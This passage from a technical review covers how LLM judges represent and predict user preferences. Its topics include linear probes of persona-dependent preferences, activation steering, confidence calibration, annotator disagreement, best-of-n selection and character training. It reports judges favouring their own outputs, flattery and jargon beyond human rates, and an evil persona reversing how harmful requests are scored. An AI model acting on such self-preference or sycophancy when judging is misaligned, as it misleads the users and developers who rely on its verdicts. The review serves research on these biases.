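4. Train a linear probe to predict the utilities from these activations, then test it on other tasks.
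5. Add a persona to the prompt, collect new choices and fit new utilities. Apply the old probe, with its weights unchanged, to activations recorded under the persona.

For the default assistant, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.867 with the utilities of held-out tasks on Gemma and 0.943 on Qwen.

A probe could predict utilities well just by recognising a task's subject, since a model may tend to choose mathematical tasks, for example. As a control, the researchers trained another probe on the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into numbers describing its content. This second probe predicted the utilities less well for both models, and the gap was wider on topics left out of training. This control is stricter than the one in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an earlier report on the project, which used a far smaller encoder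 until a reader objected.

A text encoder that sees only the task also cannot explain why a task's score changes with the persona. In one test, two ten-sentence biographies differed only in the last sentence, which described the person as, for example, fascinated or bored by talks on AI. Comparing the two biographies, the probe ranked the task that matched this sentence first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases on Gemma and 26 of 28 on Qwen. A single relevant sentence in a biography can therefore change how the model represents a task.

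### The evil persona

The hardest test used a persona who enjoys cruelty and despises constructive work. On Gemma, this persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.146, so copying the assistant's preferences would predict its choices slightly worse than guessing. The predictions of the probe trained on the assistant correlated with the persona's utilities at +0.243. The probe's weights did not change, so the persona must have changed the activations along the direction the probe reads. This result is the main evidence for a shared mechanism.

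The researchers also compared harmful requests with harmless rewrites of them. Under the default assistant, the probe scored the harmful requests 4.52 lower than the rewrites. Under the evil persona, it scored them 1.15 higher. The text encoder did not reproduce this reversal. The reversal appeared only on Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations at the end of a reply they had already written into the prompt. At the end of the user's message on Gemma, and at both positions on Qwen, the gap shrank but the harmful requests still scored lower.

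The probe's correlation of 0.243 with the evil persona's utilities is also modest, accounting for about 6% of their variance. The assistant's preferences correlate with those utilities at −0.146, so reversing them would give +0.146. The probe improves on the reversed preferences by only about 0.10, much less than the 0.39 gap between −0.146 and +0.243.

The result may also depend on details of the set-up. The earlier report gave −0.16 for the same character, although a probe trained on a different villain reached 0.68. That report used different samples of tasks and activations from a slightly different point. The project's main claim has become more cautious. An earlier abstract of *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* described the representation as "largely shared across personas", while the October 2026 version claims only that some preference information transfers.

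### Transfer across seven personas

Gilg and colleagues trained a separate probe on each of seven personas: the assistant, the evil persona, a mathematician, a power-seeking strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, and Aura, an AI that believes it has experiences. They tested each probe on the other six personas. In all 42 combinations, the probe predicted the new persona's utilities better than the training persona's own utilities did. The average correlation was about 0.44.

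The probes' predictions still reflected a good deal of the persona they were trained on. For the 30 combinations that did not involve the assistant, the table compares these predictions with three sets of utilities.

| Utilities of | Average correlation with the predictions |
|---|---|
| The persona used for training | 0.67 |
| The persona being predicted | 0.43 |
| The default assistant | 0.38 |

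The probe's predictions resembled the training persona more than the persona they were supposed to describe. This could happen even if the model doesn't retain the old preferences, because a probe trained on the mathematician may learn to score anything mathematical highly and would keep doing so when the model plays the slacker. The results also give little support to the idea that the assistant remains unchanged beneath every persona, because the leftover part of the predictions resembled the mathematician slightly more than the assistant.

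Training the probe on several personas reduced the problem. With the number of training tasks fixed at 2,000, the average correlation on a new persona rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. A developer who wants to monitor a judge under many profiles should therefore train the probe on many of them.

Personas trained into a model's weights gave mixed results. On Llama 3.1 8B, a probe from the ordinary model beat the baseline for all eleven trained characters, although the researchers chose the best layer for each. On a version of Qwen trained to be sadistic, transfer was close to zero in both directions (−0.10 and +0.05). Training may sometimes create new preferences where a prompt would only redirect existing ones. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* found a similar contrast for facts. Training Llama 3.3 70B on in-character answers moved the character's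 false beliefs by only 0.05 on a scale from 0 (false) to 1 (true), while training it on bad medical advice, which made it broadly malicious, moved false claims about historical atrocities by 0.28.

### Steering the choice

To test whether the direction influences choices, Gilg and colleagues added it to the activations of one task in a pair and subtracted it from those of the other. On Gemma under the evil persona, the chance of choosing a given task ranged from 6% when they steered against it to 94% when they steered towards it. Steering only one of the two tasks gave a range of 26% to 72%. The assistant's direction influenced choices under every persona tested. The researchers chose the strongest setting after seeing results, so the exact range is exploratory.

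Steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. That may explain why steering with a direction from layer 31 moved choices by only about 17 percentage points in the earlier report.

Steering had much less effect on Qwen, although the probe predicted utilities even better there than on Gemma. In a pilot with ten pairs, steering moved choices by at most 6 points at a strength that worked well on Gemma, and by 5 to 17 points at much greater strengths. Qwen sends each token through only part of its network, and such models often respond weakly to this kind of steering. Gilg and colleagues also suggest that a larger model may have room to keep different personas' preferences more separate.

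Even on Gemma, the direction is not necessary for choosing. When the researchers removed it from the activations, 98% to 99% of choices stayed the same. Removing a random direction changed more choices. The model must have other ways to reach the same choices, so calling this one direction "the shared mechanism" overstates its role.

In another experiment, the researchers copied activations from the end of one prompt into a second prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order. In a sample of 200, this reversed about 84% of choices. When the second prompt contained two unrelated tasks, it still reversed about 31%, so part of the copied signal was to pick the first or second option regardless of the task, rather than a preference between tasks.

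### Preference or compliance?

Gilg and colleagues found that steering pushed the evil persona towards whichever task they steered, including helpful ones. This counts against the explanation that the probe measures how well a task fits the persona prompt and that steering makes the model follow that prompt more closely, because steering would then push the evil persona towards harmful tasks. Steering also worked when the persona description came in an earlier message, and they had trained the probe without any persona prompt.

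Prompts with conflicting preferences provide further evidence. A prompt might describe the model as loving mathematics and hating cheese, and the task might be a mathematics problem about cheese. The prompt doesn't settle whether to choose that task, but changes in the probe's score still had a correlation of 0.88 with changes in the model's choices.

These tests make simple compliance an unlikely explanation, but the probe could still be detecting a more general signal that a task is the one to act on. Gilg and colleagues acknowledge that they have not excluded every explanation of this kind. The probe reads each task by itself, so it cannot be detecting which of two options the model is about to pick. But every task in the training data is a request that the model is about to fulfil or refuse, so the probe could be detecting readiness to do the task.

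Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) met the same difficulty with facts in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. When they told Gemma that it was "opposite day" and it should give wrong answers, a probe for factual answers reversed. The probe may have been tracking which answer was appropriate in the conversation, so they trained a new one on both normal and opposite-day prompts. The new probe still reversed during role-play, but only for questions related to the role, and a story clearly framed as fiction had a much weaker effect. The equivalent control for preferences would be to train the probe on normal choices and on prompts that tell the model to pick the task it likes less.

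### Steering away from self-preference

Steering can also change verdicts on finished answers. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce self-preference in Llama 3.1 8B, which compared its own news summaries with GPT-3.5's. A majority vote of three other models decided which summary was better. The researchers averaged the judge's activations over unbiased verdicts, subtracted the average over biased ones, and added the difference back as a steering vector. They also tried direct preference optimization and a steering vector found by optimization. The table gives the share of verdicts that each method reversed when the prompt used to build the vectors did not say which model wrote each summary.

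| Method | Wrong votes for its own summary | Correct votes for its own summary | Correct votes for the other summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged vector | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Optimised vector | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Preference training | 49% | 11% | 8% |

The averaged vector removed nearly all the biased votes, but mostly by making the judge reject its own summaries, good or bad. A rule of always choosing the other summary would score 100%, 100% and 0%. Preference training corrected fewer errors but did much less damage. A vector meant to make a judge choose like Ines could fail in the same way, by always favouring the shorter answer, so a fair test needs some pairs in which Ines chose the longer one.

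*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports that models tended to prefer the name of whichever model their prompt identified them as, which is weak behavioural evidence that a persona can redirect a model's self-preference.

### Traits that models resist

Some personas may be harder to adopt than others. *Persona vectors* describes a way to find a direction in a model's activations for any character trait from a written description. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, applied this method to 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. For each trait, they subtracted the model's average activations when told not to show it from those when told to show it, then used the difference to steer the model. An LLM judge scored how strongly the trait appeared, from 0 to 100.

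A trait counted as "natural" if it scored at least 70 without steering and rose by no more than 10 with it, "steerable" if it started below 70 and rose by at least 10, and "intractable" if it started below 70 and barely changed.

| Model | Natural | Steerable | Intractable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24 | 28 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 29 | 18 | 5 |

The table omits the trait "evil" for gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the examples needed to build a vector. All nine traits related to working as an agent, such as resourcefulness, were natural in both models. Exaggeration was the easiest trait to amplify in both. The models differed most on general personality and style, where Qwen had 16 steerable traits and gpt-oss had seven. A persona that works with one judge may therefore have little effect on another.

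True resistance was rare. A natural trait has little room to rise on a 100-point scale, so its small gain does not show that the trait would be hard to suppress. Ines would learn more from a test of whether steering can suppress a default such as thoroughness, but Zeng and colleagues did not systematically steer traits downwards. They also did not compare their results with random vectors, and gpt-oss-20b judged its own answers.

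### From choosing as a persona to judging for a person

Gilg and colleagues' personas chose which task they themselves would do next, whereas a judge working for Ines reads two finished answers and predicts which one she would choose. The judge may represent its own rating of each answer alongside a separate estimate of hers, and the task experiments don't show which of these the probe would read.

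In a task closer to judging, Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, had Qwen2.5-14B support or oppose value statements, such as one on legal abortion, and found the direction along which its activations varied most. Steering along this direction also changed how positive the model rated news headlines, and the effect appeared in all eight models tested. This suggests that different kinds of judgment share a mechanism, though it is not evidence about different personas. The paper also reports a correlation of 0.995 between statements' values along this direction and their values along one for true and false statements about alphabetical order. Any two directions that separate the same two tight groups of statements will agree almost perfectly, so this figure is less striking than it looks.

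When steering pushed the model towards a false answer, the model often wrote reasoning that supported it, for example by placing "i" before "h" in the alphabet. This is another reason not to rely on a judge's explanation of its verdict.

Wording may also matter. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025) compared prompts asking models to imagine being a person in a situation with prompts asking them to consider such a person. The overall structure of the emotion ratings stayed much the same, but models rated distressing situations as less unpleasant and less unfair when given the third-person prompts.

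An experiment could connect the two tasks directly, using pairs of answers that real readers have labeled with their own preferences. Researchers would train a probe on the model's own preferences between those answers, with no profile in the prompt. They would then record activations for each answer under two prompts, one telling the model to be the reader and one asking what the reader would prefer. The informative pairs would be those where the reader disagrees with the model's default preference and the model correctly predicts the reader's choice.

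If judging for a reader redirects the same mechanism as playing that reader, the probe's ranking should reverse under both prompts. If the judge represents the reader's taste separately, the ranking should reverse when the model plays the reader but keep its default order when the model predicts the reader's choice. Steering along the probe's direction would then show whether the judge's own rating can influence its prediction. The experiment would need the opposite-day control, a comparison with random directions, and readers whose tastes differ in more than length. Otherwise, removing length from the activations, as Mukherjee and Sitaram did, would remove the preference that distinguishes Ines from Tomas.

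## Whether the judge knows when it is guessing

A judge that cannot tell which training plan Ines would prefer may still be useful if its confidence is low, because a developer can then ask her. But a judge's confidence may reflect only what most readers would choose.

### Measuring calibration

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a judge's confidence is from its accuracy. Researchers sort the verdicts into bins by confidence and compute

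ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|.

Here nᵢ is the number of verdicts in bin i, N is the total, and accuracyᵢ and confidenceᵢ are averages within the bin. Suppose a judge gives 100 verdicts. It reports 90% confidence on 60 of them and is right on 45 of those (75%). It reports 60% confidence on the other 40 and is right on 22 of those (55%). The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 and 5 points, so the ECE is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points.

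A low ECE does not make confidence useful. This judge is right 67 times in 100, so it would have an ECE of zero if it reported 67% every time, but that confidence would not help a developer find the doubtful verdicts. Researchers therefore use other measures too. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct verdict has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, and assigning confidence at random gives 0.5. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, with a correct verdict counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and always reporting 50% gives 0.25.

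### Three sources of confidence

A developer can ask the judge to state its confidence as a number, read the probability it assigns to the token that names the winner, or run it several times and count how often it gives the same verdict. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares these methods on JudgeBench. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE), in percentage points, for five of the paper's 14 judges.

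| Judge | Verdicts right | Stated number | Token probability | Agreement across ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77–85% | 12 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64% | 18 | not tested | 35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63% | 26 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-4o | 50–51% | 39 | 45 | 47 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42–43% | 47 | 54 | 54 |

The judges were mostly overconfident. For most of them, stated confidence was the least misleading of the three measures, though not for DeepSeek-R1. Agreement across runs measures how consistent a judge is, and a judge can make the same mistake consistently. GPT-4.1 was right 63% of the time, and its expected calibration error of 35 points implies that its ten runs agreed about 98% of the time.

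The figures for the weaker judges may be too high. Guessing would be right half the time, so a score of 42% suggests that the scoring counted something besides wrong choices as errors, perhaps verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. Tian and colleagues do not explain these scores.

Token probabilities become less informative when the judge reasons first. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how widely GPT-4o spread its probability when choosing between MT-Bench answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.114 without reasoning and 0.012 with it. The reasoning has usually settled the verdict before the model states it, so a high probability shows little more than that the verdict follows from the reasoning.

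*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) uses a fourth source, a linear probe that predicts from the judge's activations whether its verdict is correct. The probe's calibration also depends on whose labels it was trained on.

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had 13 judges assess whether a small model's answers to eight kinds of task were correct and state their confidence. The eight judges in the main test, all small open models, had an average Brier score of 0.41, much worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always reporting 50%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest judge, scored 0.23, only slightly better than that baseline. Neither this study nor Tian and colleagues' includes a model released in 2026, so current judges may be better calibrated.

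### An unsure judge and a divided group

Suppose a judge reports a 70% chance that a night-shift nurse will prefer the short training plan. It may have good evidence that 70% of nurses prefer the short plan. Or it may know that nurses all agree, but be only 70% sure that they prefer the short plan. Over many such questions, both kinds of report would be calibrated for a randomly chosen nurse. Asking one nurse would remove all the uncertainty if nurses agree, but would reveal little about the group if they are split.

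Suppose that 70% of nurses prefer the short plan, and the judge chooses it with 100% confidence. The judge is perfectly calibrated if the correct label is the majority's choice, but 30 points overconfident if the correct label is the choice of one randomly chosen nurse. Labels from small panels give a result between these two. A majority of three randomly chosen nurses would pick the short plan 78% of the time, so the judge would be 22 points overconfident. In all three cases, the verdict doesn't show that 30% of nurses prefer the long plan.

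A developer could instead ask the judge for the share of the group that would choose each answer and its confidence in that estimate.

### What judges do when people disagree

Such splits are common. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined the individual votes behind two preference datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of answers) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). After setting aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference, the paper found that annotators disagreed about the winner on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs.

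They then read samples of these disagreements to find the causes, and often found more than one. Length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, and formatting in 20% and 32%. Errors in an answer played a part in only 14% and 24%. In one case, a 356-word answer about whether to give a gold or silver necklace was paired with a 53-word one. The samples were small, but they suggest that many disagreements resemble the one between Ines and Tomas, rather than being mistakes by careless annotators.

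The researchers also ran an LLM judge that could declare a tie. The table shows how often it named a winner.

| Human preferences | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the winner | 73% | 65% |
| Agreement on a tie | 43% | 52% |
| Disagreement | 74% | 57% |
| Disagreement with strong preferences on both sides | 76% | 65% |

The judge named a winner about as often when people were sharply divided as when they agreed. Zhang and colleagues argue that it should have declared more ties, but a three-to-one split is not a tie, and the prompt did not ask how many people would agree. The results show that we can't tell from a verdict whether people were divided, but they don't show that the judge would have failed to predict a division if asked.

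Standard reward models also fail to show when readers disagree. Using a small gap between two answers' scores to pick out divided pairs gave an AUROC of 0.40 to 0.49, no better than guessing. Zhang and colleagues then trained a model to predict an average score and a variance for each answer, where a high variance means that readers are likely to differ. Its AUROC was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted people's choices as accurately as a standard model. Another model that predicted the whole distribution of ratings reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These gains are modest, but they show that a model can learn something about disagreement without losing accuracy.

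### Using the judge's whole distribution

A judge's probabilities also contain information that its top choice leaves out. Suppose a judge gives each of two plans a score out of 9. It gives plan A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8, and plan B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 4. The most likely score is 7 for both plans, but the average is 7.4 for plan A and 5.8 for plan B.

Wang and colleagues compared the two methods using four judges and two benchmarks. The average was more accurate than the top choice in 92 of 120 cases, largely because it broke ties. When GPT-4o scored RewardBench answers without reasoning, its top scores tied on 17% of pairs, and the averages were right on 72% of those.

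These tests concern pairs with one accepted winner. On MT-Bench, the researchers measured accuracy only where the human voters were unanimous. They separately checked whether a wide spread in the judge's probabilities meant that people disagreed, and found only a weak correlation. For GPT-4o it was between 0.19 and 0.27 on MT-Bench. On HelpSteer2 it was 0.36 for correctness ratings and 0.24 for helpfulness, but −0.01 for wordiness. The wordiness ratings record how wordy an answer seemed, not whether the rater liked it, but they give no reason to expect a judge's spread to reveal disagreement about length. *Beyond Single-Point Judgment* (2025) addresses the problem by training judges to match the distribution of human ratings.

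### Stronger leanings than people have

A judge can also misrepresent a group by favouring a trait more often than its members do. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of answers that GPT-4o had rewritten to differ mainly in one trait: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. There were 100 questions for each trait, and three people judged each pair. The paper uses "miscalibration" to mean the share of pairs on which a model disagrees with the human majority, a measure that does not involve the model's stated confidence.

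Across all traits, models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs. The four reward models did so on more than half the pairs that tested jargon or vagueness, and they favoured both traits much more than people did. They also chose the list-formatted answer 89.5% of the time, but people usually liked the lists too, so the disagreement rate was only about 15%. The three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed most from people on length and vagueness. They chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

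A model could favour the trait as often as people do but on different pairs, so matching the human rate would not be enough. The reward models came close to the human rate for flattery but often disagreed with people about which flattering answers were better.

Part of the excess may come from training data. In a sample of the reward models' training pairs where only one answer used jargon, annotators chose that answer 54% of the time. A model that learns from this narrow majority that jargon usually wins can come to prefer jargon almost every time. Further training on pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses reduced the average disagreement from 39.4% to 32.5%.

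### Answering only when confident

In *selective judging*, a developer accepts the judge's verdicts above a confidence threshold and passes the other cases to a person or a stronger model. *Coverage* is the share of cases in which the developer accepts the judge's verdict. A higher threshold usually raises accuracy but lowers coverage, as Dong and colleagues' threshold did on PRISM.

Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a way to choose the threshold that comes with a guarantee:

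P(judge agrees with the human label | confidence ≥ λ) ≥ 1 − α.

Here λ is the threshold and α is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement. The guarantee itself holds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is the accepted chance of having drawn misleading calibration data. The method has four steps:

1. Collect comparisons with human labels, usually 500 in the study, and record the judge's verdict and confidence on each.
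2. Start with a very high threshold and count the disagreements among the verdicts above it.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for the size of the sample.
4. Lower the threshold step by step, and keep the last one before the upper limit exceeds α.

The third step prevents a lucky sample from setting the threshold. Suppose 200 verdicts pass the threshold and 20 of them are wrong. The observed error rate is 10%, but with δ at 0.1 the upper limit on the true error rate is about 13%. The threshold would therefore meet a target of 85% agreement but not one of 90%.

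On Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4 agreed with human labels about 78% of the time when it judged every case. Jung and colleagues used cheaper models first and passed cases to GPT-4 when those models had low confidence. This method guaranteed 80% agreement while judging 79% of cases, or 85% agreement while judging 63%. On summaries of Reddit posts, it judged 56% of cases at a 90% target. With the allowed failure rate, δ, set to 0.1, it met its targets in about 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. By contrast, accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 85% met the 85% target in 0.1% of splits.

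Coverage depends on how well confidence separates good verdicts from bad ones. Jung and colleagues therefore prompted the judge up to five times, each time with a few examples of a different annotator's choices, and averaged the probabilities, so confidence falls when the simulated annotators disagree. On AlpacaEval, this cut GPT-4's expected calibration error from 22 points to 9.5. But examples with random labels cut it to 11, so most of the improvement came from varying the prompt and averaging, not from imitating real annotators.

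People agreed with one another less on the cases the method handed off (82%) than on those it judged (90%). Handing off the more disputed cases is desirable if Ines then makes the choice herself. If an outside annotator decides, the choice may reflect a typical reader's preference rather than hers.

### When the persona changes

The guarantee assumes that the calibration data and later cases come from the same distribution. Jung and colleagues tested one violation of this assumption by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and testing on answers from others. The method still met its targets in more than 90% of splits, with slightly lower coverage. They did not test a change in whose preferences counted as correct, such as replacing Tomas with Ines, which may reverse the correct label for the same pair of answers.

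Even without such a change, the guarantee holds on average, not for each person. If 80% of cases come from readers like Tomas, with 95% agreement, and 20% from readers like Ines, with 70%, overall agreement is 90%. A developer could meet a 90% target while serving readers like Ines badly.

Afrin and Shihab prove that unlabelled data cannot solve this problem without further assumptions. Suppose a judge gives the same verdict with the same confidence for two new readers, one of whom would agree 25% of the time and the other 75%. Unlabelled cases look identical for both, so any confidence the judge reports will be at least 25 points off for one of them. A profile may help tell the readers apart, but only labels can show whether the judge has interpreted it correctly.

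A few labels can improve calibration. Afrin and Shihab tried *temperature scaling*, which divides the log-odds of the judge's confidence by a constant fitted to labelled data. When the labels came from a different task, scaling made the Brier score worse in 13% of 448 transfers between tasks. With 16 labels from the new task, it did so in 9%. They did not vary the persona, so the benefit of 16 labels from a new person is untested. Temperature scaling also keeps the judge's confidence scores in the same order, so it cannot help separate good verdicts from bad ones.

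Direct evidence on confidence under a persona is scarce. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Each model graded search results under ten personality descriptions and with no persona, and gave a confidence score from 0 to 100 after each grade. A persona low in conscientiousness, described as casual and prone to procrastination, reduced confidence in wrong grades in all 24 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. An anxious persona had a similar effect on every model except DeepSeek-V3. Models with highly conscientious personas tended to be more confident when right, but their confidence did not fall enough when they were wrong.

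Chen and colleagues describe the careless persona as better calibrated overall, but their measure doesn't establish this. It is the harmonic mean of the average confidence when right and one minus the average confidence when wrong. A judge that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence is calibrated, but it scores only 0.095. If it always reported 50% instead, it would be underconfident but score 0.5. The persona may simply have made the models report lower confidence.

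The correct grades also came from ordinary human assessors, not from people with the personalities described. The study therefore shows that a persona can change a judge's confidence, but not whether that confidence is accurate for the person described. No one appears to have published tests of this on current models.

A confidence threshold set without a persona is unlikely to remain valid if adding a persona changes how the model reports confidence. It can also fail if the persona changes the model's verdicts. In the search-assessor study by Mohtadi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B agreed less with human assessors under nearly every persona, so a threshold chosen for the standard prompt could let through more errors than intended.

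The safest option is to set the threshold with first-person labels collected under the persona in use, but a guarantee for one person requires many labels. With δ at 0.1, certifying 90% agreement with Ines would require her labels on at least 22 verdicts above the threshold if she disagreed with none of them, or 38 if she disagreed with one.

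## When a model's verdicts select or train its own outputs

A wrong verdict about what Ines prefers does more harm when it determines which answer she sees. Developers often have a model write several drafts, then show the user only the one a judge scored highest. They also train models on such verdicts, so a judge's mistake can affect later answers to other people.

### Selecting, revising and training

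*Best-of-n selection* has three steps:

1. The model writes n drafts in response to the same request.
2. An LLM judge or reward model scores the drafts or compares them in pairs.
3. The user sees the winner.

The model itself does not change, so a bad choice affects only one answer.

In *self-refinement*, popularised in 2023, a model criticises its own draft and rewrites it, often several times. The same preferences can shape the draft, the criticism and the decision to stop. A model that favours thorough plans will probably criticise a short one for lacking detail. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (Roe, Sanderson and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 finding by Wenda Xu and others that a model working on its own outputs can become more fluent while its preference for its own writing grows.

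Anthropic introduced *Constitutional AI* in 2022. The model first criticised and revised its answers according to written principles, and Anthropic trained it on the revisions. The model then compared pairs of answers, following instructions such as "choose the response which is more harmless". Anthropic trained a reward model on those choices and used it to train the model further.

*Self-rewarding training*, which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses one model as both writer and judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes how the model scores its candidate answers one at a time and how those scores become preference data. A full round has four steps:

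1. The model writes several answers to each prompt.
2. The same model, prompted as a judge, scores each answer.
3. The developer pairs a high-scoring answer with a low-scoring one and trains the model to prefer the first.
4. The updated model writes and judges the answers for the next round.

A successor called Meta-Rewarding also has the model compare its own judgments, so that its judging improves along with its writing. According to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (2026), judgments under this method agreed with those of GPT-4 and human evaluators more closely than under the original, but the improvements slowed in later rounds. Some recent experiments freeze the judge instead. In the 2026 study of social intelligence, a frozen copy of Qwen3.5-9B scored the answers while another copy trained on the scores.

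### A best-of-16 example

Suppose a model writes 16 training plans and a judge picks the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of 16 will on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The user's satisfaction usually rises by less, because the score only partly reflects what the user likes. If the correlation between score and satisfaction is r, then

expected gain = r × 1.77 standard deviations.

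Suppose r is 0.3 for the user, about what Zhang, Liu and August's reward models achieved against human ratings. The expected gain is then 0.53 standard deviations, enough to lift an average plan above about 70% of the model's drafts. With a judge that predicted the user's preferences perfectly, the gain would be 1.77 standard deviations.

The score also correlates with the model's own taste. If we assume that correlation is 0.6, the same selection moves the plan 1.06 standard deviations towards what the model prefers. The table shows how the gains change with the number of drafts, and adds a user like Ines, whose taste correlates negatively with the score.

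| Drafts | Highest score | User, r = 0.3 | Model's own taste, r = 0.6 | Opposed user, r = −0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.31 | 0.62 | −0.31 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.53 | 1.06 | −0.53 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.62 | 1.24 | −0.62 |

Each extra draft adds less than the one before, and the model's gain is always twice the first user's. Extra drafts make the result worse for the opposed user.

A user such as Tomas could gain from a judge that ignored his profile, so a gain does not show that the judge used it. Suppose the user's taste has a correlation of 0.5 with the model's, and the score reflects the user's taste only through that overlap. The correlation between score and satisfaction is then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the user gains 0.53.

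The formula assumes that the drafts are independent and that no scores tie. It also assumes a linear relationship, in which a draft that scores z standard deviations above average is, on average, r × z standard deviations above average in satisfaction. The standard deviations are measured across drafts for the same request, so if the 16 plans are nearly identical, the user may not notice a gain of 0.53 standard deviations.

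*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an equivalent formula for a score that equals the true preference plus independent, normally distributed noise. Under that formula, selecting for higher scores always helps, though the gain is smaller than the rise in score. But in the paper's experiments, the reward that stood in for the true preference sometimes fell as the score kept rising. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that selection still helps when preference and error are both normal and the preference varies more than the error. The example doesn't meet that condition. If the errors are independent, an r of 0.3 means the error has about ten times the variance of the preference. The expected gain is still positive because r is positive.

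### Which correlation to measure

The correlation in the formula has to hold among drafts for the same request, and a correlation computed across all requests can overstate it. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores had an overall correlation of 0.47 with reference scores supplied with the data, but the correlation within prompts was 0.27. Much of the overall correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good answers in general, which does not help to choose between answers to one prompt.

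Under the formula, a judge achieves a share r of the gain from perfect selection, so GPT-5 should have achieved 27%, but it achieved 21%. Ties probably explain part of the shortfall, because GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in about two thirds of pairs. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, little better than the 25% expected from guessing. The answers came from more than one model and system prompt, so the figures may differ for drafts from a single model.

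Comparing answers directly worked better, reducing ties from 60% to 4% on 7,000 pairs and raising the share of the possible gain from 21% to 61%. The 61% is somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer. Direct comparison may make the judge more sensitive to differences that matter only under the model's own preferences, so fewer ties don't guarantee a better result for Ines.

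### Training a model towards a character

Developers also use a model's verdicts to shape its default character. Anthropic's *Claude's Character* (2024) describes a version of Constitutional AI for this purpose. Claude wrote messages that a person might send about a trait, such as open-mindedness, and then wrote several responses in line with its intended character. It ranked these by how well they fitted that character, and Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character, is quoted in RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training* likening the method to Constitutional AI without any human data. People still chose the traits and checked their effects.

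The practice continues with the constitution for Claude that Anthropic published in January 2026, a long document on Claude's intended values and behaviour. Claude uses it to create training data, including "rankings of possible responses". The target preference is the character described in the document, so a correct ranking is one that its authors would endorse. Anthropic's two descriptions of this process give no figures for how often Claude's rankings meet that standard, and *Character training induces motivation clarification* notes that the exact procedure is not public.

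Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, published the first open implementation of character training. They gave three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic, loving and deliberately harmful ones. For each model and persona, the procedure was:

1. The researchers wrote about ten statements in the first person describing the character.
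2. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the statements and answered a set of prompts in character. Its answers became the "chosen" ones.
3. The small model answered the same prompts without the statements. Its answers became the "rejected" ones.
4. The researchers trained the small model to prefer the chosen answers.
5. The trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and the researchers trained it on those too.

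In each pair, the teacher's answer was the chosen one because the teacher had the persona prompt, and no judge compared the two answers. The study shows that a model can learn a character from examples, but it doesn't test whether a model's verdicts about a persona are good enough to train on. Anthropic's 2024 method depended on such verdicts.

Maiya and colleagues did use a judge to measure the results. They gave a model two traits from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. The judge read the reply and decided which trait the model had adopted, and the researchers turned 25,000 of these decisions into a ranking of traits. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving persona. Training also made models less likely to choose traits opposed to the intended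 character, such as arrogance for the loving persona.

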